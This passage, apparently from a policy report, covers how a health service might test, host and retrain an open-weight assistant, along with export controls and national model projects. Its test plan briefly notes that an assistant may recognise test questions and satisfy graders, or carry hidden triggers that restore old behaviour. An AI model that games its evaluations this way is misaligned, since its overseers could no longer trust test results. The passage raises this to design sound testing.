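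Even a stable score might not predict the advice patients receive. R1 censored its answers to nearly all direct questions on many subjects but freely summarised and translated articles about them. The health service's assistant could similarly agree that families matter and then leave the daughter out of a long answer about rehabilitation. A single score also can't show whether the assistant distinguishes a patient who would welcome relatives from one who has said he wants to decide alone. A sharp change in questionnaire results after an update can still serve as a quick warning, but the service should judge the assistant on realistic conversations.

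### A test plan for the health service

The service should decide what counts as a pass before it sees any results. It might require the assistant to suggest involving relatives in at least 85 per cent of cases where the patient would welcome it, and to press for this in no more than 2 per cent of cases where the patient wants to decide alone.

1. Test the exact file that patients will use, after any compression and with the same software settings. Give the same questions to the original download for comparison, and to the uncompressed version if the results look odd.
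2. Have people who wrote none of the training examples write 600 new cases. In 200, the patient would welcome relatives. In another 200, he has said he wants to decide alone. In the rest, his wishes are unclear or a relative may be putting pressure on him.
3. Use a selection of the cases in other forms, such as summarising a discharge letter, translating advice or drafting a message to a family doctor. Include long conversations and every language that the district's patients commonly use.
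4. Repeat a sample with no hidden instructions, with those used in training, with those planned for daily use and with unrelated ones.
5. Change one detail at a time, including names, wards, document headings and whether the patient lives alone. Have clinicians check whether the medical facts get worse when the detail changes.
6. Ask local patients and carers to judge the answers without knowing which version wrote them. They should read the worst conversations in full as well as looking at the averages.
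7. Give a few people and an AI investigator several days to look for subjects on which the assistant returns to its old advice. They should also have it continue unfinished text outside the chat format.

With 200 cases of one kind, a result of 85 per cent has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the service would need to score about 90 per cent to be confident of meeting its first requirement. If the assistant never presses for relatives' involvement in the 200 cases where the patient wants to decide alone, the true rate of pressing could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. By a common rule of thumb, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate after n trials with no failures is about 3/n.

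These limits apply only to cases like those in the test. Suppose a document heading that brings back the old behaviour appears in one of every 10,000 real conversations. If the service drew its 600 cases at random from real conversations, the chance that any of them contained the heading would be only about 6 per cent. Deliberately changing details in the test cases improves the odds of finding such a trigger, but only if somebody thinks to change the relevant detail.

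Passing the tests would therefore show only that the assistant gives the advice the service wants under the conditions tested. The old disposition could still be in the weights, and it could return when the hospital trains the model on new guidelines. The assistant might also have learned to satisfy graders and recognise the test questions as the kind whose answers they reward. The service should repeat the tests after every update or change in compression, and add each real conversation that goes wrong to the test set.

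## Hardware, hosting and the supply of new models

The health service now has a weight file that has passed its tests. Patients may use the assistant for years, during which the service will need processors, probably some rented computing for retraining, a site to download new models from, and companies that keep releasing them. Other organisations control all of these. Most of them can stop or slow the work but can't change what the assistant favours. The main exception is a company that runs the model for the service.

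### Memory, processors and money

The memory a model needs depends mostly on how many parameters it has. Running a model at 16 bits per weight takes two bytes per parameter, but retraining every weight by the usual method takes about 16: 2 for the weight, 2 for its next adjustment, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for two running averages. Training an adapter takes much less memory because only the adapter's own parameters need the extra 14 bytes each.

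Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, needs about the same memory if Moonshot kept the model the same size. The table gives the minimum memory for each task and the number of 80-gigabyte data-centre processors needed to hold it.

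| Task | 8 billion parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model at 4 bits per weight | 4 GB (1 processor) | 1,400 GB (18) |
| Run the model at 16 bits per weight | 16 GB (1) | 5,600 GB (70) |
| Train an adapter with 0.9 per cent as many parameters | 17 GB (1) | 6,000 GB (75) |
| Retrain every weight | 128 GB (2) | 44,800 GB (560) |

The text being processed also takes up memory, so real systems need more than this. Models as large as Kimi K3 usually use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces the computation needed but not the memory.

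At a rental price of $2 an hour, one processor running all year costs about $17,500. Eighteen would cost about $315,000, not counting spare capacity for busy periods. A regional health service can afford the small model but would have trouble justifying the large one.

Training the small model on local examples takes very little computing. A common estimate is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so three passes through the service's 600,000 tokens take about 9 × 10¹⁶ operations. A processor that manages 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish in less than four minutes, though loading the model and handling short examples inefficiently might stretch this to an hour. Pretraining the same model on 5.9 trillion tokens would take about 197,000 processor-hours and cost about $390,000, excluding failed runs.

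A small model is less capable. In September 2026, Mozilla used a general index of ability to compare the best models that fit on different kinds of hardware. The best model for a single server scored ten points below the overall leader, and the best for a single processor scored 23 points below. The service has to decide whether the single-processor model is good enough to explain a hip operation and ask about the family. It may be, if the service supplies reference documents.

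Chipmakers can refuse to sell more processors, and governments can ban the sales, but a processor the hospital already owns will normally keep working. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, considers both looser and stricter versions of those controls. Open weights make it somewhat easier to change supplier, because any chipmaker can adapt its software to a published model, but the alternatives may be slower. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report an estimate by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that it takes four Huawei chips to match one Nvidia chip.

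A shortage of chips does not change the training objective, but it can affect the assistant's behaviour. A hospital that is short of memory may compress its model and bring back behaviour that earlier retraining had removed, as happened with the compressed copy of R1 1776. The hospital might also train on example answers instead of using reinforcement learning, in which case it could not train the model on its local reward.

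### When someone else runs the model

A health service can rent a machine and load its own model file, or it can pay a company to run a model and send it questions. The cloud company that rents out the machine can raise the price, end the contract or refuse customers from some countries, but the service can then move the same file to another machine. The assistant will behave as before if the software and numerical precision stay the same.

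A company that hosts the model has much more influence, because it chooses the exact file, the compression, any filters and sometimes a hidden instruction. It can change any of these overnight without retraining the model. The hosting contract should name the file and its precision, and require notice of changes. Local developers should also run a short version of their tests every week, since they can't inspect the company's servers.

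Hosts can also change their prices. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on 16 August 2026, the first list-price increase for an open model. Customers who use an open model can look for another host, which limits how much any one company can raise prices. Over 45 months, the lowest price for a model about as good as GPT-4 fell roughly sixtyfold.

Much of the reported use of open models is hosted in this way. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. In August 2026, eight of its ten most used models by volume of text had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China. DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on 3 August, after Google had led for 51 weeks. According to an article in Lawfare, a law and security publication, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic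 in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026.

These figures show which models developers choose when they can switch easily, but they don't show that developers are changing the models. Someone who reaches DeepSeek through OpenRouter controls only the instructions, much like a customer of a closed model. OpenRouter is also a single company, and the payments firm Stripe agreed to buy it in August.

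### Three ways to run the training

A developer who wants to change the weights can train an adapter on its own machine, pay for a fine-tuning service, or run full reinforcement learning on its own or rented machines. The American company Thinking Machines Lab launched one such fine-tuning service, Tinker, in October 2025, and designed it to leave most choices to the customer. The customer writes the training program and runs it on an ordinary computer, while Tinker does the heavy computation on its own processors.

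Tinker supports the standard formula for learning from example answers and several for reinforcement learning, including PPO. Customers can also supply their own formula if it uses the probabilities the model gives to tokens, which is enough for direct preference optimisation. The customer's own program calculates the rewards, so the health service could use its points for accuracy, family involvement and respect for a patient's wish to decide alone, and Thinking Machines would have no say in them.

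| | Adapter on own machine | Tinker | Full reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the objective | The local developer | The local developer | The local developer |
| What can change | The adapter's weights | The adapter's weights | Every weight |
| Who chooses the starting model | The local developer, from any weights it has | The local developer, from Tinker's list | The local developer, from any weights it has |
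| Who can stop the work | Nobody outside, once the files are in place | Thinking Machines | The cloud company, if the machines are rented |
| What the developer keeps | The adapter | The adapter, which it can download | A complete new set of weights |

Because the adapter can be downloaded, the hospital could still run it if Thinking Machines closed the service or dropped the chosen model from its list. The hospital would need to have stored its own copy of the original weights. Services that fine-tune closed models usually keep the result on their own servers, so a customer who leaves loses the trained model and has only the training examples.

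With Tinker, the hospital would also be sending its training text to another company. Sending invented cases about broken hips shouldn't cause much trouble, but sending real conversations with patients might breach the hospital's duty of confidentiality. Training a small model on 2,000 examples is simple enough to do in-house, so the hospital would probably gain little from Tinker. Tinker is more useful to a developer who wants to adapt a model far too large for its own machines.

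Full reinforcement learning needs the most hardware, because it keeps several models in memory at once. For an 8-billion-parameter assistant, retraining takes 128 gigabytes. A frozen copy for the KL penalty, a reward model of the same size and a separate copy for writing answers add 16 gigabytes each, bringing the total to 176. Using an adapter cuts this sharply, and because switching it off restores the original model, no separate frozen copy is needed.

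Generating the answers often takes longer than training the model on them. Sixteen answers to each of 2,000 questions, at 300 tokens an answer, come to 9.6 million tokens. If one processor generates 2,000 tokens a second by working on many answers at once, a single pass takes about 80 minutes. At $2 an hour, ten passes would cost less than $30, far less than paying people to make and check the judgements behind the reward.

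DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that training R1 cost $294,000, the best-known figure for reinforcement learning on a leading model. This is based on 147,000 processor-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 each. It covers training an experimental forerunner called R1-Zero, creating example answers and training R1 itself.

The $294,000 figure leaves out the cost of DeepSeek-V3, the model that R1 started from. DeepSeek put V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, 19 times as much. Neither figure includes salaries, earlier experiments or the purchase of the processors. A local developer can reasonably leave out the cost of the starting model, though, because anyone can download V3. The $294,000 is a fair guide to what a ministry might pay for computing to repeat such a run with its own rewards, if it already had staff who knew how to do it and the run worked first time.

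### What developers do with open models

Most developers who use open models also use closed ones. In the 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79 per cent of developers used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones, and 50 per cent used both. But open models reached production, meaning regular use by customers or staff, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

The survey asked 1,411 developers what made open models difficult to use.

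| Obstacle | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| High computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Difficulty evaluating or comparing models | 18% |
| Difficulty fine-tuning or customising | 18% |
| Performance not good enough | 17% |
| No major challenges | 12% |

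Mozilla concludes that the problem is tooling, not money or ability. Computing costs top the list of problems, but developers who had given up on open models named cost about as often as those who still used them, and were more likely to complain about operating the models. Company size also made little difference to how often open models reached production. A survey can't prove what caused a project to fail, but the pattern fits the health service, whose training run costs a few dollars but which needs someone on call to deal with server failures, including at weekends.

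Only 18 per cent named fine-tuning as an obstacle. This may mean that retraining is fairly easy, or that many developers never try it.

Cheung and Wang cite a finding by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that Alibaba's Qwen family has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the most of any family there. Hugging Face counts compressed copies as derivatives, along with adapters, merged models and fully retrained ones. A compressed copy is meant to behave like the original. The total is therefore better evidence of how many people build on Alibaba's choices than of how many have tried to change them.

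This concentration also makes Hugging Face important. Either the site or the developer who uploaded a model can remove it. In April 2024, Microsoft published the model WizardLM-2 and soon withdrew it because the company had skipped a required test for toxic output, but people who already had the files posted them again. A removal affects those who haven't downloaded the model yet. The health service should keep at least two copies of its weights, tokeniser (the file that divides text into tokens) and software on its own storage. It should also record each file's checksum, a short code calculated from the contents, so that it can detect later changes.

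### China's draft export controls

The health service's next model may well come from China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) says that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. On 16 October 2026, the Chinese government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports.

The announcement by China's Ministry of Commerce and its science ministry (商务部, 2026) includes the draft list, on which the public could comment until 15 November. It also introduces a duty to register certain transfers, which took effect at once and lasts until the revised list comes into force. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license its use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. They must state the recipient, the destination country, the purpose and the expected price.

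EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes the draft's tests for large models, which include training with 10²⁶ operations, having at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranking in the global top ten in certain assessments. Kimi K3 meets the parameter test. Pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model on 5.9 trillion tokens takes about 350 times less computation than the 10²⁶-operation threshold. Reaching that threshold would cost about $139 million on the assumptions used above.

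The ranking test is harder to predict. It concerns performance, use or efficiency, and the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count. A small model with very many users could conceivably qualify.

The draft would restrict open releases only lightly, even for listed technology. The ministry's spokesperson, quoted by the Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, said that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, issued more or less as soon as a company applies. Technology already public through open release or academic papers would fall outside the controls. A European hospital that has downloaded a published Qwen model would therefore need no permission from Beijing.

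If the hospital instead asked Alibaba to install a restricted, unpublished model on the hospital's own servers, that would count as an export, while access to the same model over the internet would not. The rules therefore make it easier to rent an unpublished model than to obtain a copy, although a local developer needs a copy to retrain the weights freely. EconoTimes reports that Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing, told Reuters he sees a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad.

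Releases continued after the announcement. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights were public within a week, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account affiliated with state television as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them for use overseas. Researchers at major Chinese laboratories were still asking whether the rules covered training or running models on foreign-owned servers abroad.

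The draft would give open releases an automatic licence, which is milder than some earlier proposals. In May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed a three-tier system, according to Cheung and Wang. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic open-source technology, but frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and technology central to national security would in principle stay closed. In July, the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access, and CNAS notes that the options went as far as barring public release.

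Opinions differ on what the draft means for later models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) takes it as a sign that Beijing is leaving the supply open while showing that it could close it. Vivek Chilukuri's later analysis for CNAS, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, calls the draft a potential shift in China's long embrace of open-weight models and considers the implications for other countries' AI sovereignty. However, Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (August 2026) points out that observers had been predicting a more closed Chinese system since January 2025, yet releases had continued.

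The *Straits Times* reading seems the most accurate. China has good reasons to keep releasing open models, since it has far less computing power than the United States and developers elsewhere can improve and spread them. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes open development as part of China's response to American chip controls. But the government now has a procedure that every listed release would pass through, and it could make the automatic licence conditional by changing the rules.

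Companies can also close their models without a government order. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba released most of the Qwen family but kept Qwen 3 Max for paying customers. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted full release and managers put more weight on revenue. Such a dispute may matter more than the export list to a developer waiting for the next small Qwen model.

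### The American debate on a ban

The United States had no legal tool for controlling published weights in August 2026, according to Cheung and Wang. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. By July 2026, the discussion in Washington had turned to banning open-weight models from particular countries or requiring labels showing where a model comes from. Mozilla reported in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

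Any ban would be hard to enforce against copies people already have. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Cloud companies, chip suppliers and download sites are the most likely places to apply pressure, since each serves many users. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether a ban could be implemented and what it would mean for digital sovereignty.

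An American ban on Chinese models could affect a hospital in another country through its suppliers. If the hospital's American cloud company stopped running Qwen, the hospital would have to move its copy of the model to another company or to its own machine. If Hugging Face removed the Qwen models, the hospital would need another source for the next version. The weights it already had would stay the same in both cases.

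Customers of closed models have less protection against losing access. In early June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's latest products because of their hacking abilities. It had removed them by 9 July, as FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) reports. Controls like these can interrupt a customer's access to a model on the developer's servers within days, and the customer has no copy of the weights to run instead.

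### Whether a downloaded copy is a dependency

Critics argue that free weights can tie a country to a foreign supplier, just as cheap equipment once did. An article in Lawfare compares China's open models with its earlier expansion in telecommunications. According to the article, Ethiopia came to depend on a network from one Chinese supplier, and needed years and a rival Chinese supplier to recover its bargaining position. In this comparison, open weights take the place of subsidised equipment and are useless without the surrounding technology.

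The Chinese legal scholar Zhang Huibin describes a similar effect with approval. In a passage that Cheung and Wang quote, he argues that countries using the models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) say that wide adoption of Chinese open-weight models may reshape how countries get technology and whom they rely on, and they urge governments to study how people use the models.

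A downloaded copy of a model can't be withdrawn. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) contrasts this with closed models, where three providers account for about 88 per cent of American companies' production use over the internet. Its writer works for Reflection, which develops open models, so he has an interest in the answer. But scholars in China, where officials face the same choice, have reached the same conclusion. A domestic closed model would keep data in the country and allow oversight, but its owner could still cut off the service, a risk that only possession of the weights removes.

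For an 8-billion-parameter model, the reply is mostly right. A telephone network needs its maker's spare parts and engineers, whereas a weight file runs on several companies' processors using freely available software. If Alibaba disappeared, the hospital's assistant would still give the man with the broken hip the same answer. The comparison with telecommunications works better for a model like Kimi K3, which few organisations outside the large cloud companies can run. Most users have to rent access to it even though its weights are free.

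A hospital's copy of a model becomes outdated, however, as medicines and guidelines change, attackers find new ways to trick it, and newer models interpret what patients say more accurately. The hospital can deal with some of this through reference documents and further training, but it will probably want a new starting model every few years. The hospital will then depend on what upstream developers have released, and the new model will have its own dispositions.

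The service can't simply move its adapter to the new model. The adapter adjusts one particular set of weights, and it won't even fit a model whose matrices have different sizes. The service would have to train another adapter and repeat its tests.

The service can reuse the example answers, the 1,000 pairs judged by local people, the points for each feature of an answer and the 600 test cases. These cost far more than the processors, and no supplier can withdraw them. They are also the only part of the system that records what local people wanted, so the service should keep them in plain formats that don't depend on any one model or training service. If a new release is worse after local training, the hospital can keep running the old assistant until a better release is available.

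## What full local authority would require

The health service can keep its judgements and test cases when it changes models, but each new model comes from training that the service can't inspect or repeat. Full local authority would mean that the people a model serves, or their institutions, have an ongoing ability to set, check, change and maintain its objectives. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) proposes the strictest standard for the technical part of that authority.

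### A graph of everything upstream

Lin and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, describe training as a graph whose points are artefacts, such as a text collection, a set of examples or a file of weights. The arrows are computations, each leading from a program's inputs to its outputs. They call a model "fully open and sovereign" only if every artefact and computation upstream of it is public and free of proprietary dependencies. Anyone with enough computing power could then recreate the weights.

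The table sets out the graph for the health service's assistant, assuming that the service starts from one of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models.

| Computation | What goes in | What comes out | What is missing from public view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text, code and settings | Base checkpoint | The text and the full recipe |
| Upstream post-training | Base checkpoint, example answers, preference pairs, rewards | Finished assistant | The examples, pairs and rewards |
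| Local fine-tuning | Finished assistant, 2,000 local examples | Tuned assistant | Nothing, if the service publishes its examples |
| Fitting the local reward | 1,000 judged pairs, an AI judge's scores | Points for each feature of an answer | The AI judge's own training |
| Local reinforcement learning | Tuned assistant, points, AI judge, patients' questions | Final assistant | The AI judge's own training |
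| Compression | Final assistant | The file patients use | Nothing |

The service runs the last four computations itself, but its assistant fails the definition at the first row because one missing artefact disqualifies everything downstream. The assistant would also fail if the service kept its 2,000 examples private, although that would not reduce the service's control. Lin and colleagues distinguish openness, which is about access, from sovereignty, which is about control. A closed laboratory can fully control a model that nobody else can inspect, while a clinic can download every file behind Olmo 3 and still lack the means to rerun the training.

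The tracing also has to stop somewhere. Lin and colleagues accept well-known public datasets as starting points, and they concede that a sceptic could accuse them of just moving the boundary upstream. They answer that people can inspect and remove single items in a dataset, which they can't do with weights. That is a good reason to prefer datasets, but other models can still influence a dataset. For example, the project's own fine-tuning data came from a collection whose makers had used two language models to find and correct wrong labels.

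### What a handful of processors built

The project's first product is a reranker, a model that sorts the documents a search engine has found by relevance. Lin and colleagues pretrained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on 287 billion tokens, using one server with eight processors. This took about 1,600 processor-hours, or $3,200 at the rental price of $2 an hour assumed earlier. They then fine-tuned it on about 250,000 search queries with labelled documents, which needed only one or two processors.

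They tested the new reranker on two groups of standard search collections, using a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the list. In the first group, plain keyword search scored 0.393, the reranker 0.641 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 0.653. In the second, the reranker scored 0.547, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model 0.554 and Sol 0.572.

A small university group can therefore build a competitive model from public materials, but only for a narrow task. The reranker scores documents and can't hold a conversation. Before fine-tuning, its underlying model scored 49 per cent on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 73 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that reranking may be easy for any modern model. Training from scratch gave them control but did not improve quality. When they fine-tuned an existing 2-billion-parameter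 model, MiniCPM5, on the same data at a lower learning rate, it matched the reranker on the first group and did slightly better on the second.

The health service could use a reranker like this to choose which pages of its guidelines the assistant reads. This would slightly affect the assistant's aim, since always ranking consent forms above advice for carers would influence its answers. The larger model would still determine how the assistant gives advice.

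### Adapting someone else's weights

Regional and national projects have tried three routes to a model for general conversation. The cheapest is the one the health service took, on a larger scale. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapted Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to the languages of Southeast Asia. It continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens, 55 per cent in the region's languages, 25 per cent in English and 20 per cent code. For the Llama model, this took six days on eight rented machines with eight processors each. Including about 1,000 processor-hours of post-training, the total was about 10,200 processor-hours, or $20,000 at the same $2 rate. The model's average score on a Southeast Asian language benchmark rose from 41.5 to 61.8.

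The objectives were much less local than the languages. Models from Google and Alibaba generated about 5 million of the 7.3 million example answers in the second stage of fine-tuning. For the regional preference data, an NVIDIA model generated answers and Gemma 2 scored them. Ng and colleagues also merged the weights of Meta's original assistant back into the Llama version to limit the loss of earlier abilities, which probably also restored some of the dispositions Meta had trained into it.

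A later version depends even more on one upstream developer, Alibaba. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, from May 2026, starts from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The Singapore government paid for the further training, but its objective was to match the answer probabilities of a larger Qwen model. AI Singapore warns in the documentation that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and leaves that work to users.

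AI Singapore has some freedom to change suppliers. Its *SEA-LION v4* collection includes versions built on Gemma, Qwen and the Swiss model Apertus. The Gemma version ranked fourth of 55 models on the regional benchmark and could run on a laptop, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*.

Latam-GPT took the same route for Latin America. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) led the project and released the model in February 2026. *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About* (2026) lists it as a regional initiative trained on Latin American data, but its starting weights came from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The news agency AFP put the budget at about $550,000.

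Undoing upstream values can take up a good part of such a project. Lin and colleagues describe Thomson, a family of professional models built on Qwen. Its developers, who had up to 368 processors and nearly three dozen engineers and scientists, spent considerable effort on "value re-alignment" before they could train the abilities they wanted.

### Reusing a fully open model

With a fully open model, a local team can go back to an earlier stage of training and change it. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for European Portuguese whose developers replaced the final pretraining phase of EuroLLM-9B, an open European model. They kept the original 40 billion tokens of that phase, added about 61 billion more, and then fine-tuned the resulting model. Under the earlier cost assumptions, a pretraining phase of that size takes about 3,800 processor-hours and costs about $7,600.

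Olmo 3 allows the same approach with a stronger model. Training its largest version took up to 1.4 million processor-hours, worth $2.8 million. A ministry that starts from one of its checkpoints gets that work free, along with the records of what went into it, and can change the later stages for a small share of the cost. However, Olmo's developers worked mainly in English.

AI Singapore considered the training records when it built a version of SEA-LION on Apertus. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore says in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) that researchers need "to know exactly what data was used and how it was trained". MeditronFO, a fully open framework for building medical models, is a more direct example for the health service. Researchers at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, used Apertus as one of its foundations, according to the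 Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS, 2026).

### Training a national model from scratch

Apertus is the best-documented national model. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of public text in more than 1,800 languages, with about 40 per cent of the text not in English. The developers removed text from sites that had opted out of AI crawling, including text collected before the opt-out. The main run for the larger model took about 6 million processor-hours on a public supercomputer, which would cost $12 million at $2 an hour. That excludes salaries, failed runs and the smaller model.

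Apertus gave Switzerland benefits that an adapted model might not have provided. Its fine-tuning data includes about 46,000 examples in Romansh, a national language with some 60,000 speakers and six main written varieties. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate official documents without sending them to a commercial provider.

Apertus is weaker in general ability. Its 70-billion-parameter base model scored 65.2 per cent on a standard knowledge test, compared with 83.3 for Alibaba's earlier Qwen2.5 72B. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, told Ibrahim that when it launched in September 2025 it was about two years behind the best American models. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, improved reasoning and added images and audio, but Liip, a Zurich software agency, found that it still lagged at keeping answers faithful to the sources it was given. The project's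 leaders say they are not trying to compete with the leading commercial models.

In April 2025, the Indian government chose Sarvam, a private company, to build a national model and gave it access to 4,096 advanced processors. The next month, Sarvam released its first large model, an adaptation of a French model from Mistral, which drew criticism in India. In February 2026, it presented two models that it had trained from scratch, with 30 and 105 billion parameters, and reported that the larger one performed about as well as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. By late 2026, the leading open-weight models were well ahead of both. The government supplied much of the computing, but Sarvam chose the training data and rewards.

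| Model | Starting point | Computing | Who or what shaped the objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION (2025, Llama version) | Llama 3.1 8B assistant | 10,200 processor-hours, about $20,000 | AI Singapore chose the data; Google and Alibaba models wrote most regional answers |
| Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B | Project budget of about $550,000 | CENIA and its partners, on top of Meta's training |
| AMALIA | EuroLLM-9B before its last phase | About $7,600 for the replaced phase | AMALIA's developers, on top of EuroLLM's earlier text |
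| Apertus 70B | None | 6 million processor-hours, about $12 million | A charter by the Swiss developers; Qwen and a Llama-based reward model scored answers |
| Sarvam 105B | None | Access to 4,096 processors | Sarvam |

Apertus shows how outside models can shape even a model trained from scratch. Hernández-Cano and colleagues divided their preference-training questions into about 381,000 ordinary and 73,000 controversial ones. A reward model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 scored the answers to the ordinary questions. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored the answers to the controversial ones from 1 to 9, using the developers' written principles. Most of the candidate answers that didn't come from Apertus also came from Llama and Qwen models.

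Christian and colleagues' finding that reward models keep leanings from their base models therefore applies to Apertus too. But Apertus's developers published the data, code and checkpoints, so, unlike with SEA-LION's latest version, someone else could repeat this stage with a different judge and measure the difference.

### Whether local models reflect local values better

A nation might accept a weaker model if it gave more suitable advice. The evidence that such a model would do so is thin, and some of it is negative. Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote their own test of Swiss regional knowledge, with questions in English, German, French, Italian and Romansh. The table shows how base models scored on this test, before post-training.

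| Model | Swiss knowledge test |
|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 62.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.9% |
| Apertus 70B | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72.7% |

The larger Apertus model scored 12.5 points below a Chinese model of about the same size, and below the smaller Apertus. More training in many languages doesn't automatically teach a model about one country. The developers list Swiss text collections that they didn't use in pretraining, so a later version could do better. Apertus 8B did beat both foreign models of its size on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge in 44 languages.

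A model can also know local facts without reflecting local values. It could name every Swiss canton and still advise patients as an American website would. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested cultural fit more directly. They found that national models help with languages that have little training text, but do not always serve their intended users as well as supporters claim. They also warned that relying on this claim can lead developers to neglect safety.

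Local or open training does not remove prejudice. Swissinfo reports that Apertus can reinforce old biases even though its data is public. Text from a region reflects that region's inequalities, and a model trained on it may learn them.

These results leave open whether local objectives make a difference. Most of the projects changed the language and training text a great deal but left much of the judging to foreign models, so they barely tested a local reward. A fair test would train two copies of the same model, one with local judgements and one with a general reward, and ask local people to compare their advice without knowing which copy wrote it.

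### Whose authority it is

*Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026) argues for national models on the grounds that "whoever trains the model decides its values and refusals". The point applies to Apertus, which Schlag helps lead, as much as to a foreign company. The model's behaviour comes from the Swiss AI Charter, eleven articles that the developers wrote with Swiss constitutional traditions in mind. Schlag describes the charter as "our current view" and says training used no direct human feedback.

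The developers asked 163 Swiss residents how far a chatbot should follow each article, and counted only the 88 per cent who passed an attention check. Leaving out neutral answers, an average of 97.3 per cent agreed.

Such high agreement is weaker support than it looks, because few people would oppose clear answers or respectful communication, and the question didn't require anyone to choose between two articles. The article supporting fair group decisions can conflict with the one respecting personal autonomy in the case of the man with the broken hip. Residents ranked collective decision-making among the less important articles and human agency among the more important. Qwen received the charter's text and an instruction to score each answer, so it had to resolve such conflicts itself.

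The residents approved a document that others had written, but they did not set the objective themselves. The developers say they plan to let more people help draft the charter. Similarly, when the health service's managers write the examples, the service takes control from Alibaba, but patients and carers may have no more say than before. Managers who are short of beds may even want the assistant to favour early discharge.

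### Letting the public write the rules

The best-known attempt to give the public a drafting role took place in 2023. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote, to submit 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half.

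Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests and gave similar results on a test of political opinions. The model trained on the publicly written constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

Anthropic kept the final decision. In 2024, it added one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. The company wrote its much longer constitution of January 2026 itself. OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025, asking about 1,000 people in several countries to rate model answers and comparing their views with its rules. It adopted some of the changes this suggested and declined others. In both cases, the participants had no way to enforce their requests. Open weights remove that obstacle, since a local institution can run the training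 itself.

### Keeping control of the data

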